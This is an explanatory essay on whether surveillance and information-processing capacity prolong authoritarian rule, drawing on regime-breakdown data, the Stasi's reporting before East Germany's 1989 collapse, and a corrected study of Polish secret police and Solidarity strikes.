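# Does information-processing capacity make authoritarian regimes more durable?

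## How information could keep a dictatorship in power

In the twentieth century, dictatorships' security services watched the population using card indexes and informants, people outside the service's staff who secretly reported to it. Many services now also use databases, phone interception and facial recognition. These are all part of a state's information-processing capacity, meaning its ability to collect, store, retrieve and analyse information about people and pass it to those who decide. The best-known cases do not settle whether rulers with more of this capacity last longer, though one would expect them to.

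Romania's secret police, the Securitate, had 450,000 informants by 1989, according to earlier historical work cited in *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024). That December, party officials assembled a crowd in central Bucharest to hear Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, condemn unrest in Timișoara, and the crowd jeered him. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes Ceaușescu as apparently unaware of his own unpopularity. He was dead within four days. East Germany's regime had collapsed that autumn despite the files kept by its security service, the Stasi. But the Chinese Communist Party, which also watches its citizens closely, has governed since 1949, and North Korea's regime has lasted since 1948.

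Knowing about opponents, suppressing protest, and staying in power are different outcomes, and some of the confusion comes from treating them as one. Police can identify every dissident and still fail to prevent a mass protest. Even if the government suppresses that protest, its own generals can overthrow it a month later.

### From an overheard remark to an order

Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Authoritarianism Transforms* that a regime must know what people think or plan before it can try to control them. They treat gathering information and analysing it as separate tasks. Using a piece of information takes five steps: collecting it, storing and retrieving it, analysing it, reporting it to the ruler, and acting on it.

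In an invented example, mechanics at a tram depot in a provincial city agree to stop the trams on Friday and march on the governor's office. To learn of the plan, the police need someone at the depot who hears of it and tells them. The organiser spent two months in jail in another city six years ago, so an officer has to find that file in time. An analyst has to decide that this plan is serious and that four hundred other reports of grumbling from the same week are not. The city's security chief has to report the conclusion to the capital. The ruler then has until Thursday night to act, for example by arresting the organiser or raising the mechanics' pay.

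If any one of the five steps fails, the trams stop even though the other four worked. If the informant is the organiser's cousin, the police never hear of the plan. If a clerk filed the old conviction under another spelling of the surname, the organiser looks like a first-time complainer. Overworked analysts may not read the report until the following Tuesday. A security chief who told the capital last month that the city was calm has a strong reason to write "isolated dissatisfaction over shifts". And if the local police refuse to make the arrest, even a flawless file is useless.

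If each of the five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed together only about 33 per cent of the time. Perfect collection, with an informant in every workshop, would raise that to 41 per cent. Even that figure is probably too high, because somebody has to read every extra report.

Rulers do not always take the last step of acting on information. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) starts from the puzzle that rulers whose reliable security forces could prevent protest sometimes allow it, even when it leads to social conflict. Better information would not have helped those rulers, because they already had the means to act but held back.

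### What counts as a regime falling

A regime is the group and the rules that determine who governs, and it can outlast any one leader. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle and under the same rules, so *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts one continuous regime. In Iran in 1979, by contrast, clerics ousted the shah's circle, brought in a new elite and wrote new rules, so one autocratic regime replaced another.

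Geddes and colleagues catalogued 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Dictators lasted about seven years on average, and regimes about twice that. About half the time, the regime survived the dictator's fall. Using how long leaders last to measure how long regimes last therefore leads to a serious underestimate. When regimes did break down, more than half were replaced by another autocracy rather than a democracy.

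Regime durability is how long a regime lasts. It can also be measured by collapse risk, the probability that a regime in power at the start of a year falls during that year, with a lower risk meaning greater durability. Modest differences in annual risk add up quickly. In the same catalogue, military regimes failed at about 13 per cent a year and monarchies at about 2 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, a military regime would have about a one-in-four chance of lasting a decade, and a monarchy about a four-in-five chance.

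A regime can end when officers or other insiders seize power in a coup, protesters force the leadership out, the ruling party loses an election and hands over power, rebels win a civil war, or a foreign army invades. Occasionally the ruling group itself changes the rules and lets different people into power.

After 2000, coups ended a smaller share of the dictatorships that fell, and protests a larger share. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extended the Autocratic Regimes data to 2017. Of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests 16 per cent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9 per cent and protests 23 per cent, which put protests level with elections as the most common ending. The later percentages are based on only 41 collapses, excluding foreign invasions, so 9 per cent is about four coups.

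This shift may not be permanent. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, and finds that regime endings come in waves. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and again in the 1920s. Coups, the most common ending over the whole period, were especially frequent in the 1960s and 1970s. Djuve and colleagues also define a new regime more loosely than Geddes and colleagues do. Where the two datasets overlap, Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes. The Iranian monarchy from 1925 to 1979 is one regime in the Geddes data and three in the Djuve data, with breaks at the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Estimates of how long dictatorships last therefore depend partly on what counts as a new regime.

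The value of surveillance to a dictatorship depends heavily on how the regime is threatened. An informant in a tram depot can help the ruler deal with a protest march, but guarding against a coup requires informants among military officers. Neither kind of informant helps much against a foreign invasion.

### What a ruler gains by knowing

The most direct benefit of information is that it helps the police with preventive repression, which means acting against likely opponents before they organise rather than crushing a protest under way. Protest organisers have to find each other, raise money, train and meet somewhere, and Choulis and colleagues point out that secret police can infiltrate each of these activities. Arresting the few people doing the organising may prevent the protest.

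Repression works best when it is targeted, meaning that it punishes identified opponents. Indiscriminate repression, which punishes whole groups or places, can drive people with no strong views into opposition, because staying at home protects them less if the police will beat them whether or not they protest. Targeted repression requires much more information about individuals, since a government must know a great deal to pick out eight opponents in a district but little to send troops throughout it.

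Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* builds a theory on that difference. It divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who are likely to start a protest, and moderates, who might join one. A ruler who cannot tell them apart does better to spend money on public goods for everybody, which will not win over the radicals but can keep the moderates from joining a protest. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, locking them up is cheaper and the ruler can cut that spending. The theory covers stable dictatorships without large resource revenues, and it implies that citizens can end up worse off because their government knows more about them.

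Surveillance can also deter people whom the police never arrest. This effect depends on how likely citizens think they are to be detected, so a security service with a fearsome reputation may deter more people than the information it holds would justify.

A ruler can also use the same tools to watch ministers, generals and provincial officials. Given the long history of coups, this may be where information is most useful. Frantz and colleagues cite research on China, where censors often leave complaints about local corruption online, apparently so that the leadership can monitor its own officials. Such complaints can also alert a government to problems it can fix before people protest, such as a town without clean water. This is the only route to longer rule that leaves the townspeople better off.

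### What the watching costs

Daylight arrests, torture and the knowledge that a neighbour is informing can anger people who had no quarrel with the government before. Choulis and colleagues acknowledge that this anger could cause the protests the police are there to prevent. Whether fear or anger has the stronger effect on protest is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between countries.

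Gathering and processing information takes money and people, but spending more does not reliably give a regime more control. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski 2024) uses a formal model to show that higher security spending can coincide with weaker repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems inside the services get worse. This is also a problem for researchers, because many studies use budgets or headcounts to measure a security service's capability.

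Security agents who collect secrets for a ruler also learn the ruler's own. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski 2018) models two ways in which these agents can exploit their position. They can gain political influence at the ruler's expense, or they can make money from corruption that takes nothing directly from the ruler. In the model, the ruler is more likely to survive when agents can seek only political influence, because opportunities for corruption distort their incentives to prevent threats.

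The remaining danger, which fear produces, is that a ruler who receives a thick file every morning may stop worrying too soon.

### The dictator's information problem

The more people fear a ruler, the less truthfully they tell him what they think. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2001) calls the result the dictator's dilemma, in which every dictator is insecure about how much support he really has. In an earlier book, Wintrobe argued that the more power a dictator has, "the more reason he or she has to be afraid".

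The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for saying in public what is safe instead of what one believes. In a conversation with Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, he stressed that people dislike doing this and would stop if enough others stopped first. But nobody knows how many others are ready to stop, and the first person to speak openly may be left alone.

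In a group of ten people who all loathe the government, one might protest alone, another might join once one person is out, another once two are out, and so on up to a tenth who needs to see nine. If the first person protests, all ten end up in the street. But if the person who was waiting for one companion waits for two instead, the first protests alone and goes to prison. A perfect survey of opinion would find the same ten opponents in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the police would have to know how many others each person needs to see protesting, which the people themselves may not know until the day. Kuran told Mounk that there had been dozens of self-immolations in Tunisia before the one that set off the uprising of 2010–11, and that the earlier ones had led to nothing comparable.

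Gehlbach and colleagues turned Wintrobe's argument into a model to see whether repression really leaves a ruler less secure. Neither the ruler nor the opposition can observe directly whether the ruler is popular. Both see a public signal, which one can picture as a crowd in a square. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular ruler gets them with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression because frightened people cheer. If *p* is the chance, before anyone sees the crowd, that the ruler is popular, then after cheering the chance becomes

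*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

If *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.1, as in a mild regime, cheers raise the ruler's estimate from 30 per cent to 81 per cent. If *q* is 0.5, they raise it to 46 per cent. If *q* is 0.9, as in a thoroughly frightened country, they raise it only to 32 per cent, so a cheering crowd provides almost no evidence.

Repression also makes it easier, in the model, for the ruler to call out the security forces. In a mild regime the opposition believes the cheers and stays at home. In a very repressive one the ruler distrusts the cheers but can mobilise easily, and does. The ruler is in danger at moderate levels of repression, when he was unlikely to be popular to begin with. He then gambles that the cheers are sincere, while the opposition gambles that they are not. Gehlbach and colleagues think Ceaușescu lost that gamble. So Wintrobe's conclusion does not follow automatically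 from the premise about fear. However, the model assumes that mobilising always works, which the events of 1989 give some reason to doubt. It also gives the ruler and the opposition the same information, whereas a secret police force is supposed to give the ruler more, and does if its informants tell the truth.

But informants report to officers, and officers report to superiors who have careers to protect. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Putkaradze, 2024) models the top of this chain, where advisers report to the ruler. In the model, the ruler corrects policy according to the gap between the plan and the situation advisers describe, and the advisers distort their reports a little more whenever things go badly. An adviser who started telling the truth would make the country appear to get worse overnight and would have to explain why, so the lies accumulate. Control works for some months to a year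 and then slowly decays, while the ruler still believes the government is doing a reasonable if imperfect job. Much of this follows from the assumption that deception never shrinks, and the system becomes more stable when Putkaradze relaxes it. Still, the tram depot's security chief has a similar incentive to distort his reports, and more informants at the depot would not remove it.

### Why proof is hard

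Comparing how long dictatorships with more and less information-processing capacity lasted can mislead about whether that capacity kept them in power. Threatened regimes may build more surveillance because they are threatened, so surveillance and unrest would appear together even if surveillance works, and a simple comparison would make it look useless or harmful. Other differences between regimes can lead the comparison to overstate the benefit of surveillance, since a rich, well-administered state can afford cameras but might have survived without them.

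The timing of the ratings also causes problems. After protesters toppled Tunisia's regime in 2011, the country experts who rate digital repression (such as internet shutdowns, online censorship and monitoring) recorded a steep drop for that year. A same-year comparison would make low repression appear to precede the collapse, when the collapse caused the low score. Frantz and colleagues therefore use the previous year's rating. This puts the events in the right order, but it doesn't account for a ruler who expected unrest two years ahead and bought equipment for digital repression in response.

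There are also very few collapses to study. The 41 between 2001 and 2017 amount to 3.8 per cent a year, which implies roughly 1,080 regime-years of observation. If half of those regime-years had high surveillance, and high surveillance cut the annual risk of collapse from 4.3 to 3.3 per cent, one would expect about 18 collapses in the high-surveillance half and 23 in the other. Chance could easily produce or hide a gap of five. Researchers' estimates of how digital repression affects regime survival have the same limitation.

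Most of the evidence is secret. Choulis and colleagues note that preventive repression is typically not observable, which makes it hard to assess. When there is no protest, the police may have arrested the organisers beforehand, or nobody may have wanted to protest. Security archives could help to distinguish these cases, but they open mainly after a regime has fallen, so historians know most about the secret police of fallen regimes.

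An instrumental variable can partly address the problem of reverse causation. It is a source of near-random variation in a cause, and researchers use it to estimate the cause's effect when they cannot assign the cause at random. Suppose a government is putting cameras in its towns, and installation is cheap along an old telephone trunk line that engineers laid decades ago with no thought of protest. Towns on the line get twenty more cameras than similar towns off it, and they have two fewer protests a year. Since the extra cameras were installed because of the line and not because of unrest, a researcher can divide two by twenty and estimate that ten cameras prevent one protest a year.

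The calculation is valid only if the line affects protest solely through cameras. If it also brought jobs, people in those towns may have had less to protest about, and the calculation would wrongly attribute that effect to the cameras. Statistics alone cannot rule this out, so the researcher has to know the towns. The method also needs many places that differ in their exposure to surveillance, so it suits comparisons of towns or counties within one country far better than comparisons of whole regimes. The result is usually an estimate of the effect on local protest, and a reduction in local protest does not necessarily keep a government in power longer.

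## East Germany: the Stasi's files and the collapse of 1989

Few security services have watched a population as closely as the Stasi watched East Germans. At the end it had about 91,000 staff, according to the historian Walter Süß's chapter in Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015). DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) covered a study that raised the estimate of its informants in 1989 from 174,000 to about 189,000. The Stasi Records Archive's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS* uses the higher number, which comes to one informant for about every 90 citizens. Roughly one East German in sixty worked for the Stasi, either as staff or as an informant.

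The Stasi left behind 111 kilometres of files and about 41 million index cards from some 5,700 indexes, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives*. One person could have cards in many indexes, so the number of cards doesn't show how many people the Stasi watched. The Stasi could collect more than it could use. In the late 1980s its equipment could tap at most 4,000 domestic telephone calls at once, but Arno Polzin notes in Münkel's reader that the Stasi had far too few people to maintain the equipment and evaluate the calls.

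### One report's route to the Politburo

Münkel (2024), in *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, compared the Stasi's 1989 reports to the leadership with the minutes of the Politburo, the ruling party's top committee. The minutes referred directly to only one report, dated 21 April, on what opposition groups were planning for the local elections of 7 May.

Such information often began with an informant, for instance a member of a church discussion group who met regularly with a case officer. If the informant mentioned a name the officer did not know, the officer sent a request to Department XII, the registry. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, the registry's clerks kept separate card indexes of real names, cases and aliases, and searched them only when an operational unit asked. The twelve main indexes at headquarters alone held more than 18 million cards.

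The officer could then open a check on the person and, if the suspicion grew stronger, a full case. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* describes how informants in such cases exploited their contacts with the target. Informants also helped with *Zersetzung* (decomposition), covert measures to split opposition groups and unsettle their members. Officers could carry out this preventive repression without a report reaching the Politburo.

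Information for the leadership passed from county offices to district offices and then to Berlin. The Central Evaluation and Information Group (ZAIG in German) in Berlin selected what mattered and wrote the report. Copies went only to named recipients, who had to return them after reading.

Very little of this information reached Erich Honecker, the party leader. ZAIG, the Stasi's analysis unit, wrote 239 domestic reports for the leadership in 1989. Honecker received 50 of them, about one every six days, before his colleagues removed him on 18 October. His handwritten marks show that he saw them, though Münkel leaves open whether he took them seriously. The minutes that cite the April report date from 9 May, eighteen days after the Stasi wrote it and two days after the vote. However, the Stasi's minister, Erich Mielke, also briefed Honecker in private, so the minutes probably understate what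 Honecker knew.

The Stasi computerised part of this work from the 1970s. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, ZAIG supervised the computer centre and the Stasi's part in SOUD, a system through which communist security services exchanged data. But the main indexes of people and cases were still on cards in 1989. The electronic records are harder to reconstruct than the paper ones because the Round Table, a forum in which opposition groups and the old ruling party negotiated, decided in February 1990 to have the electronic storage media destroyed. Its members feared that the data might fall into the wrong hands.

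### Thirty-six years without another uprising

In June 1953 half a million East Germans took part in a revolt, according to Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). Soviet troops crushed it. Officials announced 25 deaths, but Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) cites archive material suggesting that hundreds may have died.

The revolt caught the Stasi by surprise. The service wrote its first situation report for the leadership at 7.30 in the evening on 17 June, when the revolt was already under way. The party blamed the Stasi for being caught unprepared, and the Stasi's minister lost his post within four weeks. In 1954 the new chief, Ernst Wollweber, demanded informants good enough to "hear the grass grow", according to Chronik der Wende's *Inoffizieller Mitarbeiter*.

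In 1957 Walter Ulbricht, then party leader, complained that the Stasi's reports on the public mood damaged the party and gave the enemy's agitation a legal outlet. By the end of that year the Stasi had stopped its regular bulletin, and it did not make the public mood a standard subject again until 1960. This differs from Wintrobe's dilemma, in which frightened people keep the truth from the ruler, because Ulbricht received at least some of the truth and objected to the reports.

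East Germans held no more mass demonstrations until 1989. The growth of surveillance does not explain this well. The Stasi had 20,000 to 30,000 informants in the early 1950s and did not reach 100,000 until 1968, when the country had already gone fifteen years without a mass demonstration.

The threat of Soviet force better explains the regime's survival in those early years. East Germans who remembered how Soviet troops crushed the 1953 uprising knew that a second one would likely end the same way. Soviet tanks went into Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968.

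Unhappy people could also leave. Nearly 200,000 did so in 1960, and more than 150,000 followed between January and mid-August 1961. Their departure removed many potential protesters, but also young, trained workers whom the economy needed. The party built the Wall to stop this loss. The Stasi knew of the plan in advance, posted staff at every railway station and street crossing on the new border, and intervened as soon as anyone protested. Because the party used surveillance and the Wall together, it is hard to separate their effects.

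The late 1980s provide a rough test, because Soviet backing weakened and the border began to open while the informant network was still close to its largest. Order broke down anyway, which suggests that surveillance could not maintain it alone. However, at the end of May 1989 the Stasi could accurately tell the leadership that the organised opposition was small, and decades of infiltration had probably helped keep it small.

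### From the May elections to the fall of the Wall

Honecker was already at odds with Moscow in January 1989. He tried to persuade a Soviet diplomat, Yuri Kashlev, not to agree at a conference in Vienna to legalise independent groups. Honecker argued that only repression could stop such groups, and that prosecuting their members would set off hostile campaigns by NATO and West Germany, according to Staadt's *Die DDR zuletzt*. His difficulty was the foreign reaction to punishing opponents, which identifying more of them would not have reduced.

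In May the opposition exposed fraud in the local elections. On 30 May the Stasi sent the leadership a long report on opposition groups and their leading members, and suggested sending loyal citizens to church events to outnumber the critics. A month later Mielke told senior officers that cooperation with allied security services was dwindling. The party leadership still believed East Germany was an island of stability, according to the Stasi-Mediathek.

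That summer thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary, which was opening its border in stages. The party told the Stasi to curb the escapes without restricting ordinary tourism, which Süß says proved impossible. Bernd Florath writes in Münkel's reader that the opposition became more determined to act in public as more people left. On 31 August Mielke asked his generals whether another 17 June was about to break out.

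The Stasi's reports became more alarming in September. On the 11th its analysts wrote that party members could hardly be told apart from other citizens. On the 19th they described in detail the new opposition organisations, including New Forum, which soon became the best known. The Stasi had informants in all of these groups and often tapped their leaders' telephones, so it knew what they were planning.

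The Stasi was less sure why the activists were gaining support. Its report of 19 September focused on their contacts with Western politicians and journalists. Other reports, mainly those on the public mood, cited shortages, travel restrictions and the party's control of the media. Münkel points out that historians now give these same causes. The leadership thus received a good explanation, but the bad one, which emphasized Western contacts, was easier for it to accept.

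Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports that about 1,200 people gathered on 4 September at St Nicholas's Church in Leipzig, where a small congregation had met on Mondays to pray for peace. From 25 September people demonstrated in the city every Monday. The authorities tried force elsewhere. On 4 and 5 October police, Stasi and soldiers fought crowds in Dresden, where trains were carrying refugees from Prague to the West. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, Mielke sent the Stasi and police against demonstrators, and officers arrested many of them.

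Two days later about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces let them. Florath argues that the rulers no longer dared to use force against so many people, and does not credit any one person with the decision. Süß adds that the Stasi especially feared that harsh action would spread the protest to factory workers. If so, the Stasi's knowledge of the public mood may have made it less willing to shoot.

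The leaders also could no longer count on Soviet troops to rescue the regime as they had in 1953. The troops were still in the country, but Mikhail Gorbachev now led the Soviet Union. Lohmann cites research indicating that his change of course had made protest less risky for East Germans.

On 10 October ZAIG wrote a long report on the marches in Leipzig, Dresden and Magdeburg. It had planned to send copies to several Politburo members, but its head, Werner Irmler, kept the report inside the Stasi. Three days later eight Politburo members received another report, on public opinion of New Forum. The analysts described sympathy for New Forum among the groups the regime relied on, and impatience with a leadership that seemed to have panicked.

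By then a power struggle had begun in the Politburo. Mielke supported Honecker's removal, which fits Dragu and Przeworski's expectation that security chiefs gain political influence at a ruler's expense. Since the mid-1950s the Stasi had needed the leadership's permission to spy on the party apparatus, so although it had informants in every opposition group, it could not freely watch the colleagues who removed Honecker.

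Honecker's successor, Egon Krenz, gave up open repression and offered a dialogue, which opponents soon recognised as stage-managed. On 6 November more than 300,000 people marched in Leipzig. In a report dated the same day, the Stasi told Krenz that people thought the previous leadership had lost their trust for good. Senior security officials considered a state of emergency, but the Politburo refused to discuss it. On 7 November ZAIG, the Stasi's central analysis unit, delivered its routine quarterly statistics on cross-border traffic. The Wall opened two days later, which surprised most Stasi staff.

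The regime ended over the following months. Parliament removed the party's leading role from the constitution on 1 December, and East Germans freely elected a new parliament on 18 March 1990.

### Hidden opinions and Monday crowds

Kuran explains the suddenness of the 1989 revolutions through preference falsification. He argues that East Europeans hid their contempt for their governments, which made those governments look invincible. Once enough people lost their fear, opposition grew explosively.

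The Stasi's reports fit this explanation, except that people had hidden their discontent from each other, not from the police. Stasi officers had heard it even from party members, but ordinary citizens could not read the reports. East Germany also had opinion polls. Lohmann notes that the Central Institute for Youth Research usually surveyed more than 1,000 people at a time, in writing and in groups, to guarantee anonymity. But those polls could not show who would join a crowd, or when.

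Lohmann puts more weight on what people learned from the marches. There were 42 mass demonstrations on Leipzig Mondays between 1989 and 1991, and Lohmann treats them as an informational cascade, in which people act on what they learn from watching others act. Each march made public some of what individuals had known privately about the regime. On this account, people who stayed at home learn a great deal when turnout surprises them, for example if 5,000 people march where everyone expected 500. They also learn more from seeing a cautious neighbour there than from seeing a well-known dissident, who would have come anyway. In this view, the demonstrations later faded because people had less and less to learn from each new one.

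Lohmann's 1997 essay includes a small model that helps show why such an uprising is hard to predict. Ten people would each gain 1 from a change of regime, which happens if at least three of them protest. Each person's private cost of protesting is drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and they protest if it is below a threshold *C*. Because the costs are spread evenly over that range, *C* is also the chance that any one person protests.

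One person's protest makes the difference only if exactly two of the other nine turn out. Somebody whose cost is exactly *C* should be indifferent between going and staying at home, so *C* must equal the chance of that happening:

36 × *C*² × (1 − *C*)⁷ = *C*.

The values of *C* that satisfy the equation are 0, about 0.036 and about 0.282. At 0 nobody protests. At 0.036 the regime falls less than 0.5 per cent of the time, and at 0.282 it falls about 57 per cent of the time. The benefits and the range of costs are the same in all three cases, and only people's expectations of each other differ.

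The historian Stephen Kotkin, in *Uncivil Society*, gives the crowds much less credit. He argues that the communist establishment brought down its own system, and compares East Germany to a Ponzi scheme that ended in a bank run. A critical essay in The New York Review of Books calls the argument stridently revisionist. The Stasi's reports on disaffected party members and the Politburo's refusal to consider a state of emergency partly support Kotkin. But the timing of Honecker's removal is hard to explain without the crowds. The Politburo had received bad news for months without removing him, then did so nine days after 70,000 people marched in Leipzig.

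### Whether more information would have saved the regime

Münkel concludes that the leadership's failure to respond was not due to a lack of information from the secret police. Of the five steps from collecting information to acting on it, the Stasi was strongest at collection. Its analysis was uneven, and Irmler's decision of 10 October shows that reports could fail to reach the people they were meant for. But the leaders had enough information to know that they were in serious trouble, and the worst failure was in how they responded.

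Süß's account qualifies this. The Stasi's leaders knew about the discontent, but the speed of the revolution surprised them. They regarded the civil-rights groups as marginal and under control, but they had underestimated the rest of the population. In the autumn, citizens who had never attracted attention joined the activists and the people who wanted to emigrate. Another hundred informants in New Forum would have revealed little about people who belonged to no group and decided on a Monday afternoon to join the demonstration.

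If the Politburo had known in August how large the October crowds would be, it could have ordered the arrest of the leading activists, but it already had their names, and Honecker had explained in January why prosecuting such people was damaging. A forecast could not have filled the shops or restored Soviet backing. It might have persuaded the Politburo to replace Honecker sooner and to relax travel rules in stages, before hundreds of thousands were in the streets. That could have given the party some time, but it would also have let more people leave, and the party had built the Wall because the country could not sustain losing so many people.

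### The damage informants left behind

The informants also affected East Germans' lives after the regime collapsed. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compares counties with different densities of informants. Because the Stasi may have recruited more people in places that were already troubled, the study compares neighbouring counties on either side of district borders. These counties tend to resemble each other, but they answered to different Stasi district offices, so the density of informants could change abruptly at the border. The study combines this comparison with an instrumental variable.

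"The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance" found that a higher density of Stasi informants led to lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. The 2019 working-paper version also reports lower incomes, more exposure to unemployment and less self-employment in the more heavily watched places. The study compares counties on either side of East German district borders, so its results could mislead if something else that matters for trust or income also changed at those borders, such as how much district officials invested in their towns.

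These harms from surveillance do not measure whether it kept the regime in power. All the counties belonged to one state and lost the same government in the same months, so comparing them cannot show how long that government would have lasted with fewer informants. Before 1989, distrust could have helped the party, because people who distrust their neighbours are harder to organise, while a weaker economy could have hurt it by giving them more to protest about.

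## Poland: secret police officers and Solidarity protests

In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) compared Polish towns that had many secret police officers with towns that had few or none, and concluded that the officers provoked protests instead of preventing them. Their 2024 correction removed much of the causal evidence for that conclusion.

The study covers Upper Silesia, a mining and industrial region in southern Poland with about a sixth of the country's people. Hager and Krakowski used formerly classified lists from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance to count the secret police officers in each of 297 municipalities for every year from 1945 to 1989. Only 49 of the municipalities ever had an officer. Officers recruited and supervised informants, so the count also roughly indicates the size of the wider network.

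One outcome is open protest. In 1980 striking workers founded Solidarity, the first independent trade union in communist Poland, which grew to more than nine million members. Hager and Krakowski found records of 276 Solidarity strikes in Upper Silesia between 1980 and 1986.

The other outcome is sabotage, which is less visible than protest. The state asked citizens to spend Saturdays cleaning streets, building schools or working extra shifts. This work was officially voluntary but compulsory in practice, and many people signed the attendance list and then did nothing. Officials recorded the value of what this work produced in each place from 1975 to 1979, and the study treats a low value per resident as a sign of sabotage. This measure is weak because a Saturday shift in a steelworks is worth more than a Saturday spent sweeping a village street, even if nobody shirks. The police also had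 good reason to station officers near steelworks, so places with more officers could have higher output even if the officers did not reduce sabotage.

### More officers, more strikes

Each additional secret police officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest (a standard deviation measures how widely values vary). Comparing each municipality with itself over time and accounting for nationwide yearly changes raises the estimate to 0.163, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.012. That is roughly one extra strike a year for every six or seven officers. Each officer was also associated with 0.067 standard deviations less sabotage (standard error 0.006).

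These estimates look more precise than they should. Comparing each town with itself over time leaves only 182 usable observations, the equivalent of 26 municipalities over seven years. Hager and Krakowski did not make this comparison for sabotage because it would have left only two municipalities. Large industrial towns also had more officers and more strikes. In a comparison between towns, controlling for population, wealth, mines, earlier unrest and other differences reduces the protest estimate from 0.076 to 0.034 (standard error 0.015).

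The police may also have put people where they expected trouble. Thomson (2023), in *The bureaucratic politics of authoritarian repression*, studied the secret police's informants across most of Poland and found that informant numbers responded to unrest. Districts with strikes or riots in June 1976 afterwards had about 324 more informants than other districts (standard error 149).

The police also recruited informants for reasons other than threats. In 1975 the party leadership divided most of Poland's 17 districts into smaller ones to weaken regional party bosses, which created dozens of senior police posts. Divided districts gained about 359 more informants than undivided ones (standard error 124). Thomson attributes this to local police chiefs competing for promotion, since their superiors judged them partly by how many informants they had. Senior officers complained that some recruits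 existed mainly to improve the figures. The number of informants therefore overstates how much the police could learn from them.

### Priests who could be blackmailed

To deal with reverse causation, Hager and Krakowski used corrupted Catholic priests as an instrumental variable for the number of officers. (Researchers studying China have relied on the weather instead.)

From 1946 the regime tried to turn priests into agents, known as "patriot priests". Some volunteered. Others had secrets the police could use against them, such as alcoholism, a wartime favour to a German officer or, in the case of Father Emanuel Grim, an alleged lover and illegitimate child. A recruited priest could visit parishioners at home and hear their confessions, and the police used what he learned to blackmail them into informing too. In the Katowice region, one informant network grew from two to 14 people in the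 first two months of 1952. Historical research links this growth to the many corrupted priests there.

The Church decided where priests served, mainly by filling vacancies, and had placed most of them before the recruitment drive began. Hager and Krakowski argue that whether a town had a priest the police could corrupt was therefore close to random. The effect on policing lasted for decades. Each corrupted priest in a town in 1949–56 was associated with 2.7 more officers there in 1980–86, or 1.2 more after controls.

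The method works only if towns with corrupted priests were not more or less inclined to protest for other reasons. This condition might not hold, because the police chose which priests to try to recruit, even if the Church placed priests without regard to politics. Hager and Krakowski checked whether protests in the 1940s, early officer numbers or data from the Prussian census of 1871 predicted where priests became agents, and found no significant relationship.

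But a census from 1871 can't capture the population changes after 1945, when Poland expelled millions of Germans from its new western and northern territories and Polish migrants took their place. A preliminary draft by Nalepa and Pop-Eleches, *Authoritarian Institutional Infiltration* (2019), found that patriot priests were concentrated in these resettled areas, where parishioners hardly knew each other and the Church was weak. The published version, *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* (2022), confirmed that the regime had more success where the Church was vulnerable. Part of Upper Silesia had been German, so the presence of a corrupted priest may partly reflect how many of a town's residents were newcomers. Hager and Krakowski's fuller models include a measure of post-war migration and compare towns within the same province, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

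The method also assumes that corrupted priests affected protest only by increasing surveillance. This is harder to believe, because priests could also influence their congregations through preaching. Grim published articles criticising the Pope. Another agent, Maksymilian Goszyc, publicly promoted a Soviet disarmament appeal, and he ran a parish in Mysłowice from 1961 until 1987, including the years of the Solidarity strikes. *Authoritarian Infiltration of Organizations* reports that infiltration weakened the Church's influence on the political attitudes of frequent churchgoers. If these priests made their congregations friendlier to the regime, they would have reduced protest, and the method would understate any backlash against surveillance.

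Hager and Krakowski looked for such side effects in neighbouring Lower Silesia. They found no evidence that protests there depended on how close a town was to a corrupted priest across the regional border, but the estimate (−0.013, with a standard error of 0.195) was too imprecise to rule out a wide range of effects.

### What the correction changed

The method's first stage uses priests and the control variables to predict how many officers each town had, and its second stage relates those predictions to protest. In 2022 Hager and Krakowski mistakenly included the controls only in the first stage. The predicted number of officers then partly reflected things like a town's wealth, so the estimated effect of officers included differences in protest that wealth had caused.

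With that mistake, each officer appeared to increase protest by 0.154 standard deviations (standard error 0.018). In the 2024 correction by Hager and Krakowski, the estimate fell to 0.038 (standard error 0.050), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.14. The data are therefore compatible with officers slightly reducing protest, having no effect, or increasing it almost as much as the original estimate implied. The sabotage estimate strengthened from −0.128 to −0.171 (standard error 0.048).

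The results of two further checks also weakened. One check uses only priests whom the Church moved to a new parish while they were already spying, since the police could not have chosen their destinations. Its result for protest is now significant only at the 90 per cent level, and only with one of two sets of controls. The other check uses the compromising information that police held on priests, and it no longer gives a significant result for protest or sabotage.

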